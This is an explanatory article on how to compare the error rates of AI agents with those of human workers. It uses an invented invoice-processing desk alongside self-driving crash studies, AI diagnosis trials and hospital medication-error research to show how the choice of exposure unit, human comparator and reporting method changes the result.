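# Comparing the Error Rates of AI Agents and Human Workers

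## What an error-rate comparison claims and where the method comes from

An error-rate comparison looks at how often an AI system gets a piece of work wrong and how often people do. Employers, regulators and AI developers use these comparisons to justify giving a job to an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and acting on files, accounts or other systems. The usual claim is that the agent makes fewer mistakes than people do. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count.

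An invented company pays 100,000 supplier invoices a year. Last year its log recorded 880 errors by human staff. The company then ran a pilot in which an AI agent processed 100,000 invoices, and the pilot's log recorded 1,680 errors. The agent's recorded error rate was almost twice the staff's, which on its own would lead a manager to cancel the project. But the raw figures don't show which people the agent should have to beat, which errors each log missed, how hard the invoices were or how much each mistake cost. Correcting for any one of these changes the verdict.

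### Four numbers and the choices behind them

An error rate is the number of errors of a stated kind divided by the exposure in which they could have occurred. Exposure means the amount of work done, in a stated unit such as miles, tasks, hours or tool calls (a tool call is one use of a piece of software by an agent). The human comparator is the group of people, working under stated conditions, whose error rate serves as the yardstick. A comparison therefore needs four numbers, errors and exposure for the agent and errors and exposure for the comparator:

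rate ratio = (agent errors ÷ agent exposure) ÷ (human errors ÷ human exposure)

For the invoice desk, this is 16.8 errors per 1,000 invoices divided by 8.8 per 1,000, or about 1.91. A ratio below 1 means the agent has the lower error rate. Subtracting 1 gives the percentage change usually reported in headlines, so 1.91 becomes "91% more errors" and 0.18 would become "82% fewer". Waymo, which runs a driverless ride-hailing service in several US cities, likewise describes the comparison of its cars with human drivers as "4 simple counts", but adds that many decisions about study design and data can affect the outcome.

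Dropping the exposure figures can reverse a ranking. California used to make companies report every disengagement, an occasion on which a self-driving test car left autonomous mode. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed these reports for December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements and its competitor Zoox had 58, but Waymo had driven so much farther that its rate per 1,000 miles was about one seventh of Zoox's (0.083 against 0.593).

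Even that second ranking may be misleading. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the companies chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and that California's motor vehicle department did not design the reports to rank companies. A firm that tests on quiet roads will have fewer disengagements per mile than an equally good firm that tests downtown. The same problem arises in an office when the agent and the staff have different task mixes, meaning different shares of each kind and difficulty of task. If the company gave its agent the awkward foreign invoices and left the routine ones to the staff, some of the gap between 16.8 and 8.8 comes from the difference in difficulty.

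Lin and colleagues describe a general mistake, which is to read records collected for monitoring or compliance as if they came from a designed comparison. They argue that for a comparative claim to hold, the measured outcome, the exposure, the domain of use, the way the data were produced and the comparator must all fit the capability in question. They advise starting from the decision and working back to the evidence it needs, because a company that starts from whatever its logs contain will tend to claim more than the logs support. Their position paper reports no new measurements and leaves open how well the scheme transfers outside driving. Still, the mistake they describe fits the invoice desk rather well, because the desk keeps its log so that supervisors can correct payments, not to compare clerks with software. The log contains the errors that somebody noticed and wrote down.

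### Why self-driving cars supply the method

Researchers have been comparing self-driving cars with human drivers for about a decade, using methods adapted from older studies of how safety equipment performs on real roads. One of those studies found that cars with both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking ran into the car ahead 50% less often than the same models without them. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that analysts could judge airbags on frontal crashes alone, since airbags only help in those crashes. Automatic brakes assist a human driver, but a fully self-driving car takes over the entire task, so its assessors have to look at crashes of every type. An AI agent that runs the invoice desk also has to be assessed on the whole task, whereas a program that only flags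 possible duplicates for a clerk is more like automatic brakes.

Driving also has unusually good data. Police forces record crashes, governments estimate how many miles people drive, and the results are public. In the United States, a federal order also requires operators of self-driving cars to report their crashes but not their mileage, so the public can't calculate a crash rate from those reports alone. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, wrote in December 2025 that to their knowledge only Waymo had voluntarily released both crash and mileage data for its deployed fleet.

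The worst outcomes are very rare per mile driven. Scanlon and colleagues give 39,345 deaths on US roads in 2024 over 3.3 trillion vehicle miles, or about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Researchers in this field have therefore had to learn to reason about harms that hardly appear in their data. Anyone judging an AI agent with access to a company's bank account will also want that skill.

The largest published result of the method comes from Waymo itself. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The published rates for crashes with any injury are 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for the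 human benchmark, which works out to about 180 crashes for Waymo and 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. For crashes causing serious injury or worse, the same calculation gives about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers.

The human figures behind those percentages come from local police records for the types of road on which Waymo operates, excluding freeways, and are adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human figure to account for crashes not reported to the police. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It compares its cars with the whole local driving population, including drunk and distracted drivers, because it wants to measure how its cars change the status quo. Waymo judges whether the cars are "safe enough" separately, by other methods, before each software release, and does not treat these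 results as proof that they are.

Waymo produced this evidence about itself. Lin and colleagues use an earlier Waymo study to illustrate a common problem in evaluating deployed AI: the operator has the mileage, logs and sensor data that a good comparison needs, but it also has an interest in the result. Waymo has done a fair amount to ease this worry. Its crash counts start from reports filed with a federal regulator, peer-reviewed papers describe its methods, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. The gap is also so wide that errors in the adjustments would have to be very large to reverse the result for injury crashes. A company that compares its own agent with its own staff has the same conflict of interest, but it usually doesn't report to a regulator or publish its data.

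### The RAVE checklist

In January 2024 a group of researchers met in Washington, DC, for two days to discuss how to make such comparisons properly. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) presents the result, the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation checklist, which makes fifteen recommendations on study quality, transparency and the interpretation of results. Its authors include staff of Waymo and of Cruise, then a competitor, as well as university researchers and insurers. *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024), a notice from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), names two of the institute's researchers among them. The agreement between companies that build the cars and insurers that would pay for the crashes is some protection against rules that favor the cars. The checklist has since helped prompt work on an international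 standard.

The authors mark most specific items as either "required" or "recommended". Much of the list carries over to office work with little change:

| Checklist item | Status | At the invoice desk |
|---|---|---|
| Address differences in reporting | Required | Find out which errors each log misses |
| Match the units of outcome and exposure | Required | Count the same thing, per invoice, on both sides |
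| Address differences in exposure | Recommended | Check whether staff and agent had the same task mix |
| Favour conservative choices | Required | Where the right method is unclear, use the one less kind to the agent |
| Account for uncertainty | Required | Give a range for each rate as well as a single figure |
| Describe where the system worked and whether a person supervised it | Required | Say which invoices the agent handled and whether a clerk could step in |
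| Ask a specific question | Required | Name the kind of error, the invoices and the staff |
| Give incidents per unit of exposure | Recommended | Report errors per 1,000 invoices |

Both error rates must use the same unit of counting, a rule that some published studies have broken. Waymo explains the mistake with two human-driven cars that each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, which makes one crash in 200 miles of driving. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then hits somebody else's car has one crash in 100 miles. It appears twice as dangerous, although each human-driven car also crashed once in 100 miles. Counting crashed vehicles on both sides corrects this. Across the United States, the two ways of counting differ by a factor of 1.8, which is enough to invalidate a comparison. An invoice desk can make the same mistake if it counts one wrong tax code entered on forty invoices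 as one error for a clerk but forty for the agent.

The advice to report incidents per unit of exposure helps prevent a less obvious mistake, which is treating unequal improvements as equal. Suppose one self-driving car goes 1 million miles per crash where the human benchmark is 750,000, and another goes 500,000 where the benchmark is 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer. Incident rates can also be added together. A desk with 6 wrong amounts and 2 duplicate payments per 1,000 invoices has 8 errors of these two kinds per 1,000. The number of invoices per error can't be added this way.

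The RAVE checklist rejects "Is a particular ADS safer than human drivers?" (an ADS is an automated driving system) as too broad, because it specifies neither the outcome nor the benchmark. It recommends asking about one system driving without a person at the wheel, one class of crash and the human drivers of one area. The equivalent question for the desk might be whether this agent, paying invoices without a clerk's approval, sends fewer payments of the wrong amount per 1,000 invoices than the present staff do on the same suppliers' invoices. The question specifies "without a clerk's approval" because the checklist warns against drawing conclusions about driverless cars from tests with a safety driver on board, and a pilot in which a clerk approved each payment is similarly poor evidence of how an agent performs alone.

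Addressing differences in exposure and specifying the exact system under evaluation are only "recommended" in the checklist, but anyone assessing an agent should probably treat both as required. An office can easily route the simple cases to the software, and the software may change under the same product name.

### Where the analogy is weak

Office work has no unit of exposure equivalent to the mile in driving. Scanlon and colleagues' paper on scientific consensus catalogued nearly 20 studies comparing self-driving cars with a benchmark, all of which used distance to measure exposure. The paper also cites the tests that insurance actuaries apply to such a unit, which should be directly proportional to expected loss, objective, and cheap to obtain and check. Invoices are objective and cheap to count, but their number tracks expected loss poorly, because a two-line bill for stationery offers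 fewer chances to go wrong than a forty-page construction claim. Hours don't help much when an agent finishes in seconds what takes a clerk ten minutes. Tool calls are worse still, since an agent that makes forty calls per invoice will show a lower error rate per call than one that makes ten, even if both send out the same number of wrong payments.

Few people record any of these units. Pan and colleagues observe that agent exposure could be measured in task-hours or tool calls, but that incident records rarely include it. Collections of agent failures can therefore show how things go wrong, but not how often. They consider the existing statistical methods ready for use on agents once the right logs exist. Lin and colleagues warn that exposure data not collected from the start may be impossible to recover later.

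In the driving comparison, the data on human drivers come from reports by police officers who had no part in the crash, and even those reports miss many crashes. When an office worker makes an error, such as paying an invoice incorrectly, no outside officer writes a report, and the worker is often the only person in a position to record it.

An error-rate comparison also depends on what counts as an error. People can broadly agree on whether a crash happened, because it involves physical contact. A payment can go wrong in several ways that differ enormously in cost: it can be for the wrong amount, go to the wrong account, go out twice, arrive late or reach a fraudster. Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main obstacles to measuring AI reliability. They would also count unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and right answers reached by unsound reasoning,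 few of which would appear in an accounts log that records only whether the supplier got the right money.

Finally, the AI system keeps changing. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence about an AI system is no longer valid once its model, source documents or tools change. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, partly because differences are harder to detect in smaller sets of data. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the effect of the whole programme so far, but it gives less information about the software now on the road. The problem is worse for office agents because developers often replace the underlying model every few months. A team that pays 100,000 invoices a year handles about 33,000 in four months. Its manager can wait for a full year's record, which will mix results from several different agents, or decide after four months with a third of the evidence.

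## Choosing the human comparator

The invoice desk's rate of 8.8 errors per 1,000 invoices is an average over ten clerks, who each process 10,000 invoices a year. The eight experienced clerks made 440 of last year's recorded errors, or 5.5 per 1,000 invoices, and the two who joined last year made the other 440, or 22 per 1,000. At 16.8 per 1,000, the agent makes 91% more errors than the desk as a whole, about three times as many as the experienced clerks, and 24% fewer than the newcomers. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the agent makes fewer errors than human staff without disclosing that the comparison was only with the newcomers.

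The right choice depends on what the company is deciding. If the agent would take over the whole desk, the average of all ten clerks is the figure to beat. If it would only take the work that the company would otherwise give to two more recruits, the newcomers' rate is the relevant one, and the agent looks rather good. People who compare agents with workers have at least seven comparators to choose from:

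| Comparator | What the comparison can show | At the invoice desk |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo average | Whether errors would rise or fall if the agent took over now | All ten clerks, with their usual checks and bad days |
| Competent, attentive worker | Whether the agent does the job as well as a person should | A trained clerk who is rested and not rushed |
| Best available expert | Whether anyone could do the work better | The most accurate clerk, or an outside accountant |
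| Worker with modern tools and a reviewer | Whether improving the human process would achieve as much | A clerk with up-to-date software, whose payments a second clerk approves |
| Person assisted by AI | Whether removing the person helps or hurts | A clerk who decides after seeing the agent's suggestion |
| Ordinary non-AI software | Whether the job needs AI at all | Fixed rules that match each invoice to a purchase order |
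| Doing nothing | Whether the agent's work is better than leaving the job undone | Old invoices that nobody has time to audit |

The last two are easy to forget because they involve no person. *Stronger Baseline Models* (2024), a paper on machine learning in healthcare, found that several published studies compared their model with no baseline, and that others left out the strong ones. Its case studies of PCR testing and heart disease show that, without a strong baseline, users may never notice that a more complex model does no better on new data than a simple one. Similarly, a simple rule may do as well as an agent on much of an invoice clerk's work. A rule that blocks any payment with the same supplier, invoice number and amount as an earlier one will stop many duplicates, so an evaluation should credit an agent only with what it catches beyond that.

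Doing nothing is the right comparator when no one currently does the work. If nobody audits a company's old invoices, an agent that finds half of the past overpayments may be worth having, even though a good auditor would find nearly all of them. But the comparison has to count the harm the agent adds as well as the errors it finds. Leaving an old invoice alone costs only the money already lost, while wrongly accusing a supplier of overcharging creates a new problem.

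### Average drivers and attentive drivers

Waymo has used several of these comparators for the same cars. Its public figures use the status quo average. The argument for this choice is that a driverless taxi on a city street replaces ordinary traffic, and a public health official wants to know whether injuries will go up or down. The choice of city matters as much as the choice of drivers. Waymo's human benchmark for crashes with any injury is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a car with a rate of 3 would be more dangerous than the average human driver in Phoenix but safer than the average in San Francisco.

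Critics object that the average is a low standard, because it includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. A sober person in a new car wants to know whether the machine drives better than they do. Waymo replies that the mileage data for a stricter benchmark are missing. Police reports can identify many of the drunk drivers who crashed, but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk.

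A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose some group, such as drunk drivers, has a share c of the crashes and a share m of the miles. The crash rate of everybody else is then:

rate of the rest = overall rate × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − m)

Nobody can calculate this exactly without m. But an analyst who knows c can set m to zero, which gives the lowest rate the remaining drivers could have and therefore the strictest test for Waymo. For sober drivers, this rough estimate should be close to the true rate, because drunk drivers probably cover a small share of all miles. The estimate would be far too low if old cars were excluded instead, because they cover a large share of the miles.

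Drunk drivers and old cars also can't plausibly account for all of Waymo's lead over the human average. If they were excluded, the remaining drivers would match Waymo's rate of injury crashes only if the excluded group had caused about 82% of the human crashes while driving almost no miles, or about 89% while driving 40% of the miles. The objection would be far more serious for a system whose crash rate was only 20% below the average.

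Insurance records partly solve the data problem because insurers know the model year of the cars they cover. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, have compared liability claims involving Waymo's cars with claims involving recent human-driven models. This comparison excludes older cars but not drunk drivers. Waymo's advantage over the recent models was only slightly smaller than its advantage over human drivers in general.

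In its pre-release readiness tests, Waymo also uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. A conflict is a situation that will end in a crash unless somebody reacts, such as a car pulling out from a side street. The engineers run the conflict in a simulator and calculate when the modeled driver would start to brake or swerve, and how hard. They then put Waymo's software in the same situation and compare the results. No real person is this attentive all day, so the model is a higher standard for attention than the average driver. The comparison also avoids the mileage problem, because both drivers face the same conflicts.

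The model is less useful for predicting total crashes, because it describes how a driver responds once a conflict has begun, and much of good driving is avoiding conflicts. Its results also depend on which conflicts the engineers choose to simulate. Still, it comes closer to what many people mean by a "safe" driver, and British law likewise refers to "careful and competent" human drivers. An agent could beat the average by never being drunk or tired and still make mistakes that an attentive person would find inexcusable.

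### Doctors, textbooks and hard cases

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of Microsoft's October 2026 study of MAI-DxO, a system in which AI models act as a panel of doctors to diagnose patients. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, against 47% for the physicians. The system therefore made 73% fewer errors than the physicians on the hard cases (17% against 64%) and 62% fewer on the emergency cases.

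The test is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam. An early version of the study, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turned 304 of the journal's published cases into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a single diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers each request but gives no hints. Another model marks the diagnosis as correct if it would lead a doctor to largely the same treatment as the correct diagnosis would.

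The physicians' score depends heavily on what resources they could use. In the early version, Nori and colleagues told 21 physicians not to use search engines, AI chatbots or other online sources, mainly because the original cases are on the internet. These physicians were right 19.9% of the time. Park Jeong-min (2026) reports, in a Korean news article headed "Better than doctors", that physicians without references scored 22% in the October version, while those with textbooks and internet search scored 36%, the figure Microsoft compared with its system's score. Access to ordinary references therefore raised physicians' scores by about 14 percentage points. The comparison without references measures what doctors remember, but in practice doctors can usually look things up.

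A harder problem is that generalists don't normally handle such cases alone. Dmytro Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the study, notes that the physicians worked individually and that the comparison left out the specialists or teams who usually take such cases. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, and nobody would count the referral as a wrong diagnosis. Nori and colleagues themselves call it unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of these cases, and ask whether such a system should be compared with a single physician or a hospital-like team.

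The right human comparator for MAI-DxO depends on where it would be used. In a large teaching hospital, the alternative is a team of specialists, and the study didn't measure how such a team would have done. In a remote clinic with one generalist and no specialist nearby, a lone physician with a textbook is a fair comparator, and the system's advantage is very large. Where there is no doctor, the alternative is no diagnosis.

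The emergency results are probably a better guide to ordinary practice than the published puzzles, because the cases are closer to what generalists see. The puzzles were selected for difficulty, and none of the patients in them was healthy, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often their system would make the serious error of diagnosing a disease in a healthy person. A separate study in *Science* in April 2026 used real hospital records. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives the result as 67% correct or nearly correct for an OpenAI model and 55% for physicians. The model was a preview version of o1, already old by then, and according to Smithsonian Magazine it worked from written documentation alone. A doctor in an emergency room can also look at the patient. Park reports that Microsoft has started a clinical study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess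 Medical Center in Boston to address the gap between simulation and practice.

### Measuring the people

Once a company has chosen its comparator, it has to measure how well those people do. Most published AI tests are poor examples of how to do this. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of human performance on questions about images, includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports, of which only 49 had a human baseline, meaning a score from people on the same test. Of those 49, one gave the resolution of people's screens and one stated a time limit, so readers of the other 48 can't tell how long people had to answer.

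*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a more detailed guide for developers of the most advanced models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts to write this standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers who use a human baseline to report who the people were, how they were recruited, their results, how their test differed from the AI's, and how the testers got them to perform well. Developers with no human baseline should explain why one wasn't feasible or appropriate and offer another comparison. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it fully and still have a bad baseline, but readers would be able to see that it was bad. Compliance was incomplete at the start. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025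 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper on human baselines by Wei and others for the complaint that developers describe models as "above human average" without defining the humans' level of expertise. The first step is therefore to recruit people who do the job. For the invoice desk, that means accounts clerks who know the company's suppliers and software. University students or online gig workers would be cheaper, but their error rate has no bearing on whether to replace the clerks.

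The second step is to give the people and the agent the same conditions. They need the same instructions, documents and tools, and a clerk who would normally telephone a supplier about an odd invoice should be able to do so in the test. Time and incentives are harder to match. In Microsoft's early study, the physicians had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Doctors with a real patient and a possible lawsuit might have taken longer. The agent doesn't get bored or hurry to finish, so testing people without their normal incentives will tend to make the agent look better than it should in the comparison.

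The AI and the humans should also be scored on the same tasks. Nori and colleagues gave the physicians only the 56 most recent cases but reported the AI's main results on all 304. The mismatch seems to have put the AI at a disadvantage, since it tended to do better on the 56, but in another study a mismatch could favor the AI. Scoring both sides on the same 56 cases avoids the problem.

The third step is to test enough people, not just collect enough answers. The 21 physicians produced 764 diagnoses, and the large number of diagnoses can obscure how few physicians were tested. At the invoice desk, a manager who tested two of the ten clerks at random would have a 62% chance of picking two experienced ones. In that case, the manager would estimate the human error rate at about 5.5 per 1,000 instead of 8.8, and giving the same two clerks another 50,000 invoices wouldn't correct the mistake.

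Finally, the report should include the spread of human scores, which an average alone would hide. Physicians in the early study got 19.9% of the cases right on average, but the best got 41%. The best score in a small sample is uncertain, though, since a larger sample would probably include someone better. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer to place an AI system at a percentile of the human sample, partly because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

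Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead propose a baseline of demographically representative adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. This suits their purpose, which is to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. A researcher who wants to know whether a system can reason or remember as well as people do should test people in general, because a sample of professors would give a distorted answer.

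An employer making a hiring decision should give almost no weight to a claim that an AI is "better than humans" at a professional task if the humans were a sample of the general public. Most adults with a secondary education have never processed a supplier invoice and would presumably do it badly. An agent could outperform 90% of them and still be worse than every clerk the employer has doing the job. Burnell and colleagues say that anyone deploying a system in a particular setting must also test it on the actual work from start to finish.

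### Comparing whole processes

Companies rarely let an agent or a person work entirely alone. Clerks have supervisors, and the software they use rejects some impossible entries. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that the unit of comparison should therefore be the combined human and AI process. The paper criticises a laboratory safety benchmark in which AI models were judged unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that even a model below that level could be useful as a second check on a person's work.

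An AI that spots fewer hazards than a rested researcher can still make the laboratory safer by working alongside the researcher. If the researcher misses 20% of hazards, the AI misses 30%, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same hazard 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of the time. For a tired researcher on a night shift who misses half the hazards, adding the same AI would reduce the share missed from 50% to 15%.

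The 6% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the researcher's misses and the AI's are unrelated. If the AI also misses every hazard that the researcher overlooks, perhaps because those hazards are hard to see, the combined process still misses 20%, the same as the researcher alone. Radpour acknowledges that the most dangerous situation is when people defer uncritically to the AI, but argues that this is less of a problem when the AI only advises. The paper has no new data on how strongly human and AI errors are related, so the 6% is an estimate under a favourable assumption.

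Trials of AI-assisted doctors suggest that a person and an AI that each perform well alone don't always perform well together. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes the evidence as mixed. In one randomised trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason statistically significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, cite research in which making an AI more accurate by itself made the human and AI team less useful, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. They conclude that tests of an AI alone and tests of a team measure different things. An employer who plans to have clerks work with an agent needs to test them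 together, and can't work out the team's error rate from their separate ones.

Tests of human-AI teams also need a control group. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* describes an experiment in which 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone, then went through the same cases again on the same day with an AI's suggestions. Any improvement could come from the AI or from having a second look. A control group that took its second look without the AI would separate the two effects.

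Suppose a clerk at the invoice desk checks every payment the agent proposes. This reviewer would have to catch at least 48% of the agent's 1,680 recorded errors to bring them below the staff's 880, and 67% to match the eight experienced clerks, who would make about 550 errors in 100,000 invoices. Catching that many would be hard, because more than 98 of every 100 payments the reviewer sees will have no recorded error. A clerk who has learned to trust the agent may catch only 30%, which would leave 1,176 errors, still more than the present staff make.

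The comparison should also include the reviewers' time. Kulveit and colleagues list time and resources among the things a team evaluation should measure. If a clerk takes ten minutes to process an invoice and two minutes to check the agent's version, reviewing 100,000 invoices a year takes about 3,300 hours, or the full working time of two of the ten clerks. A company that cites the reviewed agent's low error rate to justify the project must also count the cost of the review.

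An agent with a reviewer should also be compared with clerks who have one. A reviewer who catches 48% of errors would reduce the clerks' 880 errors to about 460. The clerks and their reviewers would number twelve people, while the reviewed agent requires two. Whether avoiding the remaining 420 errors is worth ten salaries depends on what the errors cost.

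## Counting the same errors on both sides

The invoice desk's figures so far all come from its logs, which cover the agent's work more fully than the clerks'. The agent's software stores every step it takes, and companies usually check a new system's results closely. When a clerk enters a wrong tax code, there is often no record of the error unless the supplier complains or an auditor finds it. If this under-reporting is worse for the clerks than for the agent, the clerks look more accurate than they are, and the distortion can easily exceed the real difference between the two.

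### Trimming the machine's record

Crash records have the same problem. Until a rule change in 2025, US operators of self-driving cars had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, to the federal regulator. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), human drivers generally have to report only crashes that cause an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage. Many don't report even those, for example because their insurance premiums might rise. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. By contrast, in 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches.

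Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the institute's announcement, dealt with the mismatch by cutting the self-driving record down to the crashes that a person would have reported. They began with the federal reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed for July 2021 to December 2024. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives most of the counts along the way:

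| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Collect the federal reports | 1,692 reports |
| Remove duplicates | 977 incidents |
| Remove incidents on private property, with a person driving, or without a real crash | 736 crashes |
| Keep crashes that a person would probably or possibly have reported to the police | 159 crashes |
| Keep Waymo's crashes, since only Waymo published its mileage | 89 crashes |
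| Keep crashes with no human supervising the car | 64 crashes |

The biggest cut, from 736 crashes to 159 (22% of them), relied on judgement. The three researchers read the description of each crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it, and at least two of them had to agree. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag went off. They counted a crash as unlikely to be reported if somebody complained of pain but left the scene.

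Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver, so their 64 crashes come to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places and years had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Counting Waymo's crashes of every size would probably have reversed the result. If the 22% share also holds for Waymo's driverless crashes, its cars had about 300 crashes of every size on public roads, or 6 per million miles, which is nearly 50% above the human rate.

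The comparison depends heavily on which Waymo crashes the researchers thought a reasonable person would report. They read no descriptions of human crashes, so their standard may not match what local drivers really report. But their count would have to be far too low to change the result, since Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to equal the human rate, more than three times as many as they found. They also kept the doubtful cases in Waymo's count. And they compared the crashes a reasonable person would report with the crashes people did report, which is a stricter test for Waymo if many drivers fail to report crashes they should.

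Waymo's lead was smaller in some cities. Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where about 50% more crashes would have erased its lead. In Austin its rate was 4% higher, but it had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which drivers with the overall human rate would have had about two crashes. Some of the variation between cities may also reflect task mix, meaning differences in the driving itself.

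Crash counts also include crashes that weren't the driver's fault. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often. A car hit from behind at a red light usually didn't cause the crash, so the 91% is probably the better measure of how well the software drives. Similarly, the invoice desk can include or leave out payments that go wrong because a supplier sent the wrong bank details, as long as it does the same for the clerks and the agent.

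Even injuries, an apparently objective outcome, may not be equally easy to record on both sides. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in this study. TechSpot points out that nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven without passengers, when there was nobody in the car to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver inside.

### Raising the human record

Waymo corrects for under-reporting in the opposite way, by raising the human count of injury crashes. It uses a federal estimate that 32% of these crashes never reach the police. The correction is:

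estimated true count = recorded count ÷ (1 − share unreported)

If the police record 68 of every 100 injury crashes, an analyst estimating the total has to divide the recorded count by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Adding 32% would leave it too low.

Waymo's published human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles already includes this correction. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% below it instead of 82%. Waymo's rate is well below the benchmark either way, but the correction could easily change the result for a system closer to the human rate. A system 20% below the corrected benchmark would be about 18% above the uncorrected one.

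The 32% figure is also uncertain. It is a national estimate from several sources, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities and that a confidence interval is hard to compute. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, because it has no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. People probably fail to report some of these crashes too, so Waymo's published advantage over human drivers in these crashes may be slightly too small.

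### Keeping the units the same

Neither correction helps if the two records count different things. In Waymo's example, a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed cars. In 2022, US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles across 3.2 trillion miles of driving, which works out to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

A self-driving fleet's record counts the fleet's own crashed cars, so the right benchmark is 3.3 crashed cars per million miles. Against that benchmark, a fleet with 2.5 would be 24% better than human drivers, but an analyst who used 1.9 would report that it was 32% worse. Waymo notes that this mistake is easy to make because agencies' published summaries often give the number of crashes, not the number of vehicles.

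Errors in professional work can be counted per different units, and the choice of unit changes the error rate. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?*, a study of hospital prescribing software, reports error rates twice as high per patient-day as per ordered medication, for the same errors. A patient-day counts as wrong if any of that day's prescriptions is wrong. For the same reason, a company can't fairly compare clerks scored per invoice with an agent scored per line, since one mistake in a forty-line invoice makes the whole invoice wrong but only one of its forty lines.

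Counting the same kinds of errors on both sides sometimes means leaving out real ones. Waymo excludes crashes that its cars may have helped cause without touching anything, because police data don't count vehicles that weren't in the collision. An invoice log can have a similar gap. If one clerk saves a wrong account number in a supplier's file and a colleague later pays into that account, the error may be recorded under the colleague's name or not at all.

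### How many errors professionals report

Hospitals have measured under-reporting more carefully than most workplaces. In 2002, Flynn and colleagues compared three ways of finding medication errors: watching staff give out medicines, reading patients' charts, and collecting incident reports. The Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) describes this as a large study in which direct observation found the most errors. The *Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods*, which covered 28 comparative studies, reached the same conclusion and reported that incident reports found the fewest problems.

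Direct observation is simple but laborious. An observer follows a nurse, writes down every dose, and compares the notes with the prescriptions. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, another review, treats this as the standard method and points out that incident reports have a basic weakness, because people can only report errors they know they have made.

In another comparison described by the Institute of Medicine, researchers used three methods to look for adverse drug events, meaning harm from a medicine, and found 617. Chart review found 65% of them, automated surveillance of computer records found 45%, and voluntary reports found 4%. Only 12% turned up in both the chart review and the computer records. Given so little overlap, all three methods probably missed many other events, so even 4% may overstate the share that staff report.

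Staff at two Australian hospitals reported even less. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues audited the hospitals' medication errors for *What are incident reports telling us?* According to Macquarie University, they found clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, in 27.4% of drug administrations, and potentially harmful errors in 10.2%. None of the potentially harmful errors appeared in the incident systems.

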